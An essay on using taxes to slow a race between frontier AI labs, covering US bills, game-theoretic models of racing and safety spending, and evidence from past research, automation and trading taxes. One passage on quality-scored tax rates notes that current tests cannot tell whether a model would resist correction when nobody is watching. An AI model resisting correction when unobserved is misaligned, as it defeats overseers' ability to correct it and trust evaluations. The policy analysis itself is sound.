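U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres. The Tax Foundation notes that buildings with one of the top two LEED ratings for environmental performance would keep it. Senator Ron Wyden would also end bonus depreciation for new data centres, along with other tax breaks for property investment.

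Groups that agree on little else want to end subsidies for data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* argues that state and local subsidies take money from public schools. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute argues that demand for AI is strong enough that companies will build data centres without subsidies.

The disagreement is over which tax breaks count as special treatment. Virginia's exemption favours data centres over most other buyers of equipment, so ending it would treat businesses more equally. Federal expensing is open to almost every industry, so removing it only for AI would amount to a new AI tax, and the Tax Foundation opposes it for that reason. Both changes would affect the race between developers in the same direction, because both would raise the cost of new computing capacity for research and for serving customers.

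Ramzanali reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That total covers all their business, so it overstates the support for AI.

### Whether to tax AI at all

Faivre and Cen argue for taxing AI as a complement to regulation. Tax offices already have auditors and enforcement powers, and even small companies know how to file a return, whereas new safety rules may require specialists that governments and small firms struggle to hire. A tax also lets a company find the cheapest way to reduce a harm, but a rich company may pay the tax and keep causing the harm. Faivre and Cen also think taxes are a poor fit for some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because a company shouldn't be able to pay to violate people's rights.

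Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, two tax experts writing for the Brookings Institution, are more doubtful. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, they complain that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax should achieve. Leddy reports that they expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption without raising enough to solve the country's debt problem. They would rather reform capital taxation in general, because AI's gains are likely to go mostly to its owners.

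The Tax Foundation reports that Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Brookings also published, have advocated taxes on token generation and robots. Yet *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes them comparing compute taxes to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", which they call self-defeating. The two positions are consistent if the token tax falls on people who use AI for themselves and the compute tax on businesses that use it to make something else. Economists usually prefer to tax final products, because a tax on steel can lead a railway to build with a worse material just to avoid the tax.

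This is a good argument against using a compute tax to raise revenue. It is weaker against a corrective tax, because a steelworks that expanded quickly didn't put every other steelworks at risk, whereas in Gan's three-lab model each lab's capability research puts every other lab at risk. Even *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, an economics newsletter that considers such a tax about as bad as taxes get, accepts that it may be sensible for people who want less AI.

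Slowing the race between developers requires reducing capability research, not AI use in general. If a chip tax makes a hospital give up a useful diagnostic tool, patients are worse off and the race may not slow at all. The critics' worry about lost innovation is therefore strongest when a tax covers every use of a chip but the government is concerned about only one.

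## Set the tax so that it slows research

To slow research, a tax has to make going faster less attractive compared with going slower. A tax that takes the same share of a developer's gains at either speed doesn't do this, so it can leave the companies a government is worried about racing as fast as before.

### Why a profit tax may change nothing

Suppose a government taxes AI profits at 50 percent, lets developers deduct everything they spend on research, and refunds half of every loss. The government then pays half the cost of research and takes half the profit from it. Any research that was worth paying for before the tax still is, and the best amount to spend doesn't change.

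In the contest model where teams choose how much to spend, the high-potential team invests 2 units if it wants profit and has no rival. That costs 0.1 and brings a 20 percent chance of a prize worth 1, so the team expects a profit of 0.1. The tax halves this to 0.05, but it also halves the expected profit from investing 1 unit or 3, so the team still invests 2. A team that only wants to win, and spends until it expects to break even, doesn't change its plans either, because the tax takes nothing from an expected profit of zero.

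The tax reduces investment once the deductions are incomplete:

| Treatment of research costs | Investment | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 2 | 20% |
| **50% tax, costs deductible and losses refunded** | 2 | 20% |
| **50% tax, costs deductible only if the team wins** | 1 | 13% |
| **50% tax, costs never deductible** | 0.8 | 12% |

The earlier calculations, in which a tax on the prize cut research sharply, all belong in the last row.

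Real tax systems lie in between. US companies can usually deduct a loss from later profits but don't get a refund, so a lab that fails gets no tax relief for its unused losses. If a lab belongs to a profitable company, the parent can deduct the lab's losses from its other income immediately. An ordinary profit tax could therefore slow an independent lab while hardly affecting one inside Google.

The neutral result also depends on developers caring only about money. Suppose each developer in the two-developer example thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50, on top of the lost prize. Hurrying raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 5 that the developer can't deduct. Its financial gain from hurrying is 19 before tax. A profit tax above 74 percent would reduce that gain to less than 5, and both developers would go slowly, but the US corporate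 rate is 21 percent.

### A tax on the leader's prize

Gan's three-lab model gives a way to compare taxes on different parts of a lab's value. A lab considering a one-month delay weighs the danger the delay would remove against what the lab would give up. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole development period. A lab will delay only if doing so removes a minimum amount of hazard, which Gan calls the hurdle.

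Under a common rule, the hurdle is r, the rate at which labs discount money they receive a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent. Nothing else is at stake, because some lab wins the prize however slowly they all go. The hurdle for a racing lab is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs. The sensitivity κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The last term, π, is the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the prize is Π and each lab is also worth B whoever wins, π equals Π/(Π + NB).

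The formula comes from one lab's private calculation. Arriving a month earlier gets the lab its money sooner, which is worth r, and improves its odds, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. But the lab causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so it counts only 1/N of the hazard that a delay would remove. Multiplying the lab's gains by N gives the hurdle in terms of the whole industry's hazard.

With three labs, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. A κ of 0.075 is not extreme, since a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals would have only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

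Gan doesn't analyse taxes, but we can use the formula to work out their effect. In the main case the prize, Π, is three times B. A two-thirds tax on both would leave π at 0.5, so the labs would have less money but race just as fast. A two-thirds tax on the prize alone would make Π equal to B, so π would fall to 0.25 and the hurdle would be 4.5 percent.

| Tax on the leader's prize | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
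|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **33%** | 6.8% | About 24% | 22 months | About 65% |
| **67%** | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| **85%** | 2.7% | About 3% | 37 months | About 33% |
| **100%** | 0.75% | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule, no tax** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan reports the 67 percent row as the effect of a smaller prize and the 100 percent row as a race with no contest. The figures for 33 and 85 percent are estimates based on other cases in the paper with almost the same hurdle. Even if the government took the whole prize, the risk would be twice as high as under the common rule, because each lab would still ignore most of the danger it created for the others.

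Senator Sanders's plan to take half of every large lab's shares would tax all value at the same rate. In this model, government ownership alone would therefore change nothing, and any slowdown would have to come from how the government used its shareholder votes.

A government could get the same effect from a lower tax rate by returning the revenue to the labs. If it took half of the prize and divided the proceeds equally among the three labs, the prize would fall to 1.5 times the original B and each lab's guaranteed value would rise to the same amount. π would then be 0.25, as with the two-thirds tax. But giving public money to AI companies would be hard to defend to voters, even if those companies had paid it.

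A tax on the wrong income could speed up the race. If it took half of what each lab earns regardless of who wins but left the prize untaxed, π would rise to two-thirds. Labs would then put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81 percent. A tax on ordinary AI sales might have some of this effect if the winner's reward came mostly as a higher share price, since shareholders generally don't pay tax on a gain until they sell.

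Tax authorities would also find it difficult to separate the prize from the rest of a company's income. The nearest practical version is probably a surcharge on profits above a very high threshold. Developers would have to believe, while they were still racing, that a future government would collect it from what might by then be the world's most powerful company.

### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

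The size of the prize is an assumption. Gan chose a π of 0.5, then set κ so that racing labs would use half their compute for research. The prize could instead be nine times B, with labs less sensitive to a head start. The race without a tax would look the same, but a two-thirds tax on the prize would lower the hurdle only to 5.75 percent, and labs would still use between 11 and 25 percent of their compute for research.

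The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent. Taxing away the whole prize would then leave labs using 5.2 percent of their compute for research, with a risk of about 10 percent. A common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 percent, so the tax closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. It closes 35 percent of the gap if the full-speed risk is 15 percent, and none of it if that risk is about 11.8 percent, because labs would then go at full speed even without a prize.

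Gan notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. The model uses the risk under full-speed development, which should be higher because the survey estimates don't assume that speed. Still, someone who accepts the survey estimates without adjusting them has little reason to expect much from a prize tax.

Other assumptions are that compute doubles every six months, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, that each lab spends a fixed 5 percent of its compute on safety, and that labs ignore the money they make from customers along the way. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes all three labs settle on spending half their compute on research.

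The tax also has to reach every lab. If only one lab cuts its research to 10 percent of its compute, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent. If all three cut to 10 percent, the risk is 52 percent. Gan also shows that, with three labs, a small slowdown by one leads its rivals to slow down a little if the prize is more than three times B and to speed up a little if it is less. In the main case the prize is exactly three times B, so after any prize tax that reached all three labs, one lab's voluntary restraint would encourage the others to speed up.

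### A tax that rises with profit

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that earn more as their technology advances and lose everything in a disaster. In their model, a firm keeps developing its technology as long as doing so would raise its profit by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of disaster. If continuing would raise profit by 10 percent a year and the risk is 8 percent a year, the firm continues. If the risk is 12 percent, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too.

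A flat tax has no effect in this model because only percentage growth matters. After a 50 percent tax, a rise from $10 billion to $11 billion becomes a rise from $5 billion to $5.5 billion, which is still 10 percent. Research costs nothing in the model, so this result does not depend on deductions, unlike the neutral result for the spending contest.

A progressive tax, which takes a larger share of larger profits, reduces the growth rate of after-tax profit. Suppose a company with a profit of $1 billion keeps all of it, one with $4 billion keeps $2 billion, and one with $16 billion keeps $4 billion. Each time a company's profit quadruples, the amount it keeps only doubles, so its after-tax profit grows at half the rate of its pre-tax profit.

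Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss taxes, but one of their numerical examples can be used to show the effect. If one unit of time is a year, profit grows at 80 percent a year for two firms that are level. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows continuously at a rate of 40 percent a year. It reaches the growth rate of profit after about 3.5 years, which is the latest the firms would stop. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is 78 percent. With the progressive tax, the hazard reaches the growth rate of after-tax profit after 1.7 years, when the chance is 39 percent. Any flat tax below 100 percent leaves the date at 3.5 years.

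Such a steep tax would be hard to administer. A company could split its AI business into several smaller ones to pay a lower rate, unless the tax office treated them as one. Another company could owe the top rate because of profits from a search engine unrelated to the race.

The example also assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until a disaster happens. Regular tax returns on computing might help a little, since a lab that stopped training large models would probably report less computing.

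A government could also spend the revenue on safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same two economists, describes a leading firm that gets a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or the rival firm catches up. Faster safety progress makes this kind of pacing more likely. But even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race, so funding safety research wouldn't guarantee restraint.

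### Expensive compute can make AI less safe

Developers use compute for safety work as well as for making models more capable, and a tax on chips would make both more expensive by raising the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) works out when a higher price helps.

In their model, a developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Leaving out constants, the results are

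performance = X_p^β

safety = X_s^α / performance^θ

The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ shows how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Substituting the first line into the second gives

safety = X_s^α / X_p^(θβ)

Suppose a tax makes a developer halve its compute for both safety and performance. Less safety work divides safety by 2^α, while lower performance multiplies it by 2^(θβ), so the AI becomes safer only if θ > α/β.

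If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is a θ of 1. For a developer with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, halving its compute raises that chance to about 83 percent if θ is 1.5 and lowers it to 77 percent if θ is 0.5. A developer might also divide its compute differently when the price goes up. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this in computer calculations, and the same condition held for identical developers in every case they tested, though they haven't proved it in general.

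Nobody has a good measurement of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it is low for self-driving cars, because people won't buy a car that is fast but unsafe. It might be high for an AI agent that finds security flaws, since an agent that is better at finding them is also more useful for breaking into systems.

Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, as Gan points out in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). This makes it difficult to solve the problem by taxing only the compute used for capability research, or by giving developers a credit for safety work, because a developer would have every reason to describe its training runs as safety research.

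Exempting one developer from a compute tax works like subsidising it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, moderately cheaper compute for one developer often makes a disaster more likely. A huge subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to cut corners on safety. This assumes that a better AI doesn't also bring a bigger prize, and that assumption seems doubtful.

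A government also should not automatically favour the developer that worries most about risk. If that developer is only somewhat more concerned than its rivals, helping it can lead the rivals to take more risks than it avoids. Gan's companion paper also cites research by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes are inadequate when developers disagree about the risk.

### How much time a compute tax buys

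Suppose the industry's computing capacity doubles every nine months, and a tax leaves it 20 percent smaller than it would have been. The industry reaches each level of capacity later by

9 × log₂(1/0.8) = 2.9 months

The tax causes a single delay of about three months. Capacity then keeps doubling every nine months, so after five years of the tax the industry is still only about three months behind.

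If the tax cuts purchases of new chips by 20 percent, the delay also builds up gradually, because developers keep the chips they already have. Nine months after the tax begins, about half of the capacity would still date from before it, so total capacity would be 10 percent smaller than without the tax, and the delay would be about 1.4 months.

To slow the growth itself, a government would have to keep raising the tax. Stretching the doubling time of computing capacity from nine months to a year would put capacity another 21 percent behind its old path every year. If the tax didn't change how much developers spent, it would have to add 26 percent to the price of computing after one year, 59 percent after two and 100 percent after three.

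Cutting research compute slows capability research by a smaller percentage than the cut. In Gan's models, halving the compute reduces the pace of research to 71 percent of what it was, and a 20 percent cut reduces it to 89 percent. If the three racing labs all lost a fifth of their research compute and kept their safety work unchanged, the 18-month period would last a little over 19 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent.

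Even that assumes labs split the cut evenly between research and customers. In the three-lab model, they would take all of it from the compute that serves customers. A lab that loses a fifth of its compute can keep the same amount for research by raising research's share from 50 to 62.5 percent. Every lab does this because the hurdle hasn't changed, so the tax doesn't slow research at all.

This result is too extreme because real labs, unlike those in the model, care about income from customers. Real labs may also have less room to protect their research by cutting service to customers. The companion paper reports that serving paying customers took up at most 27 percent of one leading lab's compute spending in 2026. If a lab like that lost a fifth of its compute and wanted to protect everything else, it would have to cut the compute for paying customers by about three-quarters. Most companies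 would slow their research before doing that. A compute tax would therefore probably delay research, but by less than the three months that the simple calculation suggests.

### A tax rate that falls as quality rises

A tax could instead depend on how good the winning AI is. If an independent body gives the system a quality score f between 0 and 1, the tax rate on the prize could be

t = 1 − f

A winner whose system scores 0.5 would owe half of the prize, and one whose system scores 0.8 would owe a fifth. If the prize is worth 100, raising the score from 0.5 to 0.8 saves the winner 30.

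But a developer pays for safety work whether it wins or not, and it saves the tax only if it wins. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the expected saving is 10, so the developer will do the work only if it costs less than 10. A government that wants more expensive work done could pay for part of it in advance. If the work also slows the developer down, it lowers the developer's chance of winning, and in a close race that loss may be larger than the expense of the work itself.

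The two-developer example shows how high the tax has to be. Suppose a developer that goes slowly gets a perfect score and owes no tax. If its rival also goes slowly, hurrying is worth 64 before tax and going slowly is worth 45, so a 30 percent tax on a hurried system makes going slowly the better choice. If the rival hurries, the figures are 35 and 16, and the tax has to be at least 55 percent. At a rate between those two, each developer goes slowly only if it expects its rival to. At higher rates, each goes slowly whatever it expects its rival to do.

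The tax works only if the score is very reliable. With a tax of 60 percent, a developer whose hurried system had a one-in-ten chance of passing as a careful one would keep 46 percent of its winnings on average. Hurrying against a hurrying rival would then be worth 16.1, slightly more than the 16 from going slowly. Tests of accuracy might be reliable enough, but current tests of whether a model would resist correction when nobody is watching are not.

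The government could score the system every year for as long as it earns money, and raise the tax when hidden faults come to light. This would solve part of the problem, but it wouldn't help with the worst outcomes, since a developer that causes a catastrophe has no prize left to tax. A higher charge before release, while the company can still pay it, would cover more of that risk.

### Penalties and rewards

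A government can penalise unsafe developers, reward safe ones or do both. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares penalties and rewards in a model where pairs of developers race each other. Safe development costs money, and unsafe development is faster by a factor s. If a disaster happens, the unsafe developer loses everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has earned more.

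Penalties are useful only in part of this race. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But safe development takes over without help only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the risks divide like this:

| Risk of disaster from unsafe work | What developers end up doing | What would be best for them as a group | Effect of an efficient penalty |
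|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Stops risks worth taking |
| **33% to 78%** | Unsafe | Safe | More safe development |
| **Above 78%** | Safe | Safe | No change |

Han and colleagues call the top row over-regulation. Rewards for safe developers don't cause it. In the middle range, penalties work at least as well as rewards, except when the rewards are large and very cost-effective. So they recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties once the danger is clearly high.

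A tax authority should be careful with that advice, because a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also did the public harm worth ten times the prize, unsafe development would be worthwhile for society only at a risk below about 3 percent, rather than 33 percent, and the range of risks at which a tax could over-regulate would be much smaller.

The incentives in this model also come from rival developers, which slow each other down or help each other, rather than from a government. A reward makes a safe developer faster. That is fine if the aim is more safe AI, but counterproductive if a government wants everyone to have more time. A tax credit for safe developers has the same drawback if they spend it on research.

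Weak incentives may achieve nothing. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) describes simulations of AI companies, users and regulators that started from 64 different mixtures of behaviour. When fines and rewards were both small, all 64 ended without cooperation. When both were larger, the simulations reached a stable outcome sooner.

A company may also treat a fine as a running cost if complying is too much trouble. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (2026) raises this possibility for AI, based on a model of drug companies. Once nearly every company in the model has stopped complying, restoring compliance within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have. Similarly, participants in the *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* study were more likely to keep choosing unsafe development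 after both players had chosen it. This is a reason to set a meaningful rate at the start instead of raising a token one later.

Developers may not be paid enough to prevent everyday failures such as toxic answers or bad advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing businesses. The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the developer may spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises spending, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. A payment for safety work would also raise the developer's spending, without that danger, though the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

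A regulator can also limit penalties to developers that break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that may agree in pairs to work safely and are penalized only if they agree and then cheat. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without penalty, but its rival then knows not to expect it to work safely. The regulator doesn't have to know the risk beforehand. In the model, this approach avoids over-regulation when the risk is low and produces more safe development than penalties alone when the risk is intermediate.

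The White House Accord has the voluntary promises but not the penalties. Adding penalties would help only if developers still signed, and a developer that expected to win by hurrying might not. A government could make signing more attractive by charging every developer a deposit and returning it to those that sign and keep to an agreed pace. In the two-developer example, a deposit of 20 gives each developer the same reason to go slowly as a tax of 20 on hurrying. With a deposit, the government also already holds the money if a developer goes bankrupt or causes an accident it can't pay for.

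## Check whether a tax slows research or moves it elsewhere

No study has yet shown that a tax slowed a race between AI developers. Virginia's tax on electricity used by data centres began only in July 2026, and the AI tax bills in Congress are still proposals. The most similar cases with measured effects are a US rule that made research more expensive, a South Korean cut in support for automation, and French and Italian taxes on share trading.

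### When the United States made research more expensive

For decades, US companies could deduct all their research costs in the year they spent the money. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction over five years for domestic research and 15 years for foreign research. Congress had included this change in its 2017 tax law mainly to increase projected revenue, and many companies expected a later Congress to repeal it before it took effect.

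*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) gives the example of a company that spent $304 million on research in one year. Under the old rule, it saved $63.8 million in tax immediately. Under the new rule, it saved only $6.4 million in the first year, and its savings over the whole period had a present value of $53.0 million. The company could still deduct the full amount eventually, but the delay raised the after-tax cost of its research by about 4.5 percent.

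Companies whose financial year ended in December had to follow the rule in 2022, while those whose year ended in September, October or November had one more year under the old rule. Cowx and colleagues compared 918 companies from the first group with about 90 from the second. Research spending in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rule took effect.

The December companies' tax payments rose by roughly 10 percentage points as a share of profits, and their research spending fell by an average of 4.5 percent relative to the other group. Among the most research-intensive third, it fell by 11.6 percent, or $18 billion in the first year. When Cowx and colleagues counted only December companies that had reported being affected, the average fall was the same size but could have been due to chance.

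Companies short of cash cut their research. Those with plenty of cash mostly kept it going and spent less on share buybacks, buildings and equipment. A well-funded AI lab would probably protect its research too. But a lab's equipment includes its chips, so buying less equipment could still slow its research a year or two later.

The rule could also make a company without profits pay tax. Suppose a lab has $10 billion left after its other costs and spends $12 billion on research. It loses $2 billion, so it would owe nothing under an ordinary profit tax. But under this rule it could deduct only $1.2 billion of the research in the first year, leaving $8.8 billion of taxable income and a tax bill of about $1.8 billion, before it used any losses from earlier years.

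The study covers a single year, when many companies still hoped for a repeal, so a permanent rule might have had a larger effect. The repeal came in July 2025. Plante Moran's *R&D tax credits got simpler at federal level. Not in the states* (2026) explains that companies can again deduct domestic research immediately for tax years that began after 2024.

Mike Crapo, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, says in the committee's *Working Families Tax Cuts Spur Investment and Innovation* (2026) that private research spending has risen since then. But the AI boom was under way at the same time, and Crapo offers no comparison group. The same law also made the research tax credit less generous, which offset part of the repeal's effect on the cost of research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), the two changes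 together lowered the user cost of research, the yearly return it must earn to pay for itself, by 2.5 percent.

### How strongly research responds to its cost

Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in research spending divided by the percentage change in its after-tax cost. An elasticity of −2 means that a 1 percent rise in cost reduces spending by about 2 percent. Studies of whole countries usually find about −0.5, while several recent studies of individual firms find between −1.5 and −4.

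Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, explain most of this gap with data from 19 countries for 2000 to 2021. In an average country and industry, fewer than half of the firms that do research receive the tax relief, so studies that assume they all do understate its effect on those that use it. Studies of individual firms can overstate the effect on total research, because most firms are small while large ones do most of the research. The elasticity is beyond −1.5 for small and medium-sized firms that spend relatively little on research, but close to zero for large, research-intensive firms.

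In the US study, by contrast, the most research-intensive companies cut the most. But those companies had average assets of only $1.7 billion, and many probably had little spare cash when the tax bill arrived. Leading AI developers are research-intensive but also large, so the estimate of close to zero probably fits them better. A lab that depends on new money from investors might respond more if those investors became nervous.

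Even a strong response would buy little time. Suppose a tax raises the cost of research by 10 percent for every lab in Gan's three-lab model, in which the racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months. If research compute falls in line with research spending and safety work continues unchanged, the period gets longer by these amounts:

| Elasticity | Where the estimate comes from | Fall in research spending | Length of the period |
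|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Large, research-intensive firms | None | 18 months |
| **−0.5** | Whole countries | 5% | 18.3 months |
| **−1** | Older US studies | 9% | 18.5 months |
| **−2** | Recent studies of firms | 17% | 19.1 months |
| **−4** | Highest recent estimates | 32% | 20.2 months |

The US government currently does the opposite and subsidizes research through a tax credit. The credit covers rented computer time, so a lab that owes tax may be able to claim it for some of its training runs. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the credit lowers the user cost of research by 8.6 percent. Removing it would raise that cost by about 9 percent, nearly as much as the tax in the table. A government that wanted to slow frontier research could therefore start by excluding frontier training from the credit. This wouldn't change the cost of chips that a lab owns, because the credit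 generally doesn't cover equipment.

Equipment purchases respond to tax as well. Cowx and colleagues cite work by Zwick and Mahon, who found that letting companies deduct the cost of equipment faster raised their investment by 10.4 percent from 2001 to 2004 and by 16.9 percent from 2008 to 2010. Ending immediate deductions for AI data centres might similarly lower investment in them.

A tax on all research would do a lot of damage. The Congressional Research Service notes that racing to discover something first can lead companies to overspend on research, but that across the economy the benefits to others outweigh this waste. Estimates of the total return to society usually range from two to four times what the company earns. We can infer little from these averages about research that might cause a catastrophe, but they are a good reason to keep the tax narrow.

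### South Korea's cut in support for automation

In 2018 South Korea reduced the tax credit companies received for investing in automation, which made robots more expensive to buy. *Investment Effects of a Quasi-Robot Tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that automation investment fell sharply in industries where many firms lost part of the credit, and that the affected firms employed more people. Firms that were short of money cut their investment overall, while the others shifted theirs away from robots.

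Accounts of the cut's size differ. WARC, a marketing information service, reported before the cut that the credit ranged from 3 to 7 percent depending on a company's size, and that the government proposed to lower it by up to two percentage points. ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes, says it fell from 7 to 3 percent for large firms. A company buying a $1 million robot would therefore lose up to $20,000 by WARC's account, or $40,000 by ITIF's. Either amount seems too small to explain a sharp fall in investment by itself, so some companies may have taken the cut as a sign that support for automation was ending.

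The Korean evidence shows that even a small change in tax can affect what companies buy, at least when they have a good alternative. Factories could buy a different machine or hire more staff. An AI lab that faced a tax on chips could spend more on researchers who make training more efficient, and its models might improve almost as fast as before. The manufacturers also weren't racing for a single prize, so a delay hurt them less than it would hurt a frontier lab.

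### Taxes on high-speed share trading

High-speed traders compete to react first when a price changes in one market, because the fastest can profit from out-of-date prices elsewhere. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim describe a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 to 13 milliseconds. They found that the total profit available stayed about the same as traders got faster, so much of the spending on speed only decided who got it.

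France introduced two taxes on financial trading in August 2012. One charged 0.2 percent on purchases of shares in large French companies. The other charged high-speed traders 0.01 percent on orders they cancelled or changed within half a second, once these made up more than 80 percent of their orders. Italy introduced similar taxes in 2013, charging 0.02 percent on fast cancellations above 60 percent of a trader's orders.

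The French tax on fast cancellations raised almost nothing. It exempted market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, and many high-speed firms are market makers. It also applied only to firms operating in France, so a firm could avoid it by trading French shares from London. The tax on share purchases was harder to avoid because it depended on where the issuing company had its head office, so a buyer in London owed as much as one in Paris.

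Even that tax mostly didn't apply to fast traders directly, because it covered shares a buyer still held at the end of the day, and fast traders usually sell everything before then. In *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (2017), Colliard and Hoffmann compared taxed French shares with similar untaxed ones. Trading fell by about a tenth, and shares moved from short-term to long-term investors. But fewer trades made shares harder to buy and sell, so the market worked slightly worse. In *The Stock Market Effects of a Securities Transaction Tax* (2017), Cappelletti, Guazzarotti and Tommasino found that the Italian tax on purchases widened the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more volatile.

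A Canadian fee gives clearer evidence on fast traders. In April 2012 a regulator began charging traders for each message they sent to the market. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that automated messages fell by 30 percent and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9 percent. So the fee reduced the racing activity, but some of the cost fell on other investors.

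Traders and AI labs both gain from being ahead of their rivals rather than from reaching a fixed speed, and both ignore some of the harm they cause others. But an exchange records every order, so a regulator can measure the trading race within weeks and adjust a bad tax. AI labs do their research in private, over months, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse.

Exchanges can also end the advantage of a tiny lead by collecting orders for a short period and then processing them together, as Budish and colleagues suggest. This works because every trader has to go through the exchange and follow the same rule. AI developers have no equivalent of the exchange, although most depend on the same few chipmakers.

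### Leakage and who bears the tax

Leakage can occur when a company moves its computing to an untaxed country, when an untaxed rival expands, or when a company moves only its profits on paper. The first two determine whether the race slows. If a tax reduces computing at home by 100 units and computing elsewhere rises by 40 as a result, the leakage rate is 40 percent and computing worldwide falls by 60 units.

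The company that sends money to the tax office also isn't necessarily the one that ends up poorer. With a small tax on sales, the share that customers bear through higher prices is roughly

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The supply and demand elasticities measure how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price, ignoring minus signs. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, customers bear three-quarters of the tax. If customers can easily switch to a free open-weight model, the demand elasticity might be 9, and the seller would bear three-quarters instead. Competition from untaxed models therefore shifts more of the tax onto developers, but it also lets customers avoid the tax altogether.

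### Whether research and data centres would move

Research moves easily between US states. Daniel Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) found that when the cost of research fell by 1 percent in one state, research there rose by about 2.5 percent in the long run, but nearly all of the increase came from other states.

Moving research to another country is harder. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States has some of the least generous research tax incentives but does more research than any other country. It also cites a survey that asked companies why they placed research abroad. Intellectual property protection and the supply of researchers mattered most, and tax breaks came last of nine reasons.

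Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, found that when a country let the most productive inventors keep 1 percent more of their income, the number of foreign inventors in this group living there rose by about 1 percent, while the number of domestic inventors hardly changed. AI labs employ many foreign researchers, so a tax that cut their pay could drive some of them away. A tax on chips would affect these researchers less directly.

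Since 2025, US tax law has again let companies deduct research costs immediately, but only for research done in the United States. Congress's Joint Economic Committee describes this as an incentive to innovate there instead of abroad. But the Tax Foundation argues that less research abroad may reduce American investment, and that the rule may discourage some companies from being based in the United States for tax purposes.

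A planned data centre is easier to move than a team of researchers, because a training run needs chips, power and a good connection but doesn't need to be near customers. In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90 percent of the investment by data centres that received the state's sales tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. That figure is an estimate of what companies would have done, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of real sites.

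A US lab that wanted to move its training abroad would need permission to take the best chips to some countries, because the United States controls their export. The government could refuse, or allow the export only if the company kept paying the tax. Few other governments have anything like this control, so a compute tax in Britain or Germany would drive a much larger share of training abroad than an American one.

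### The global minimum tax and trade threats

A company can often move profits without moving any researchers. It can do its research in California, sell the foreign rights to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country, and have that subsidiary collect the income. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a global minimum tax meant to limit this. If a large multinational pays less than 15 percent on its profits in one country, another country can collect the difference.

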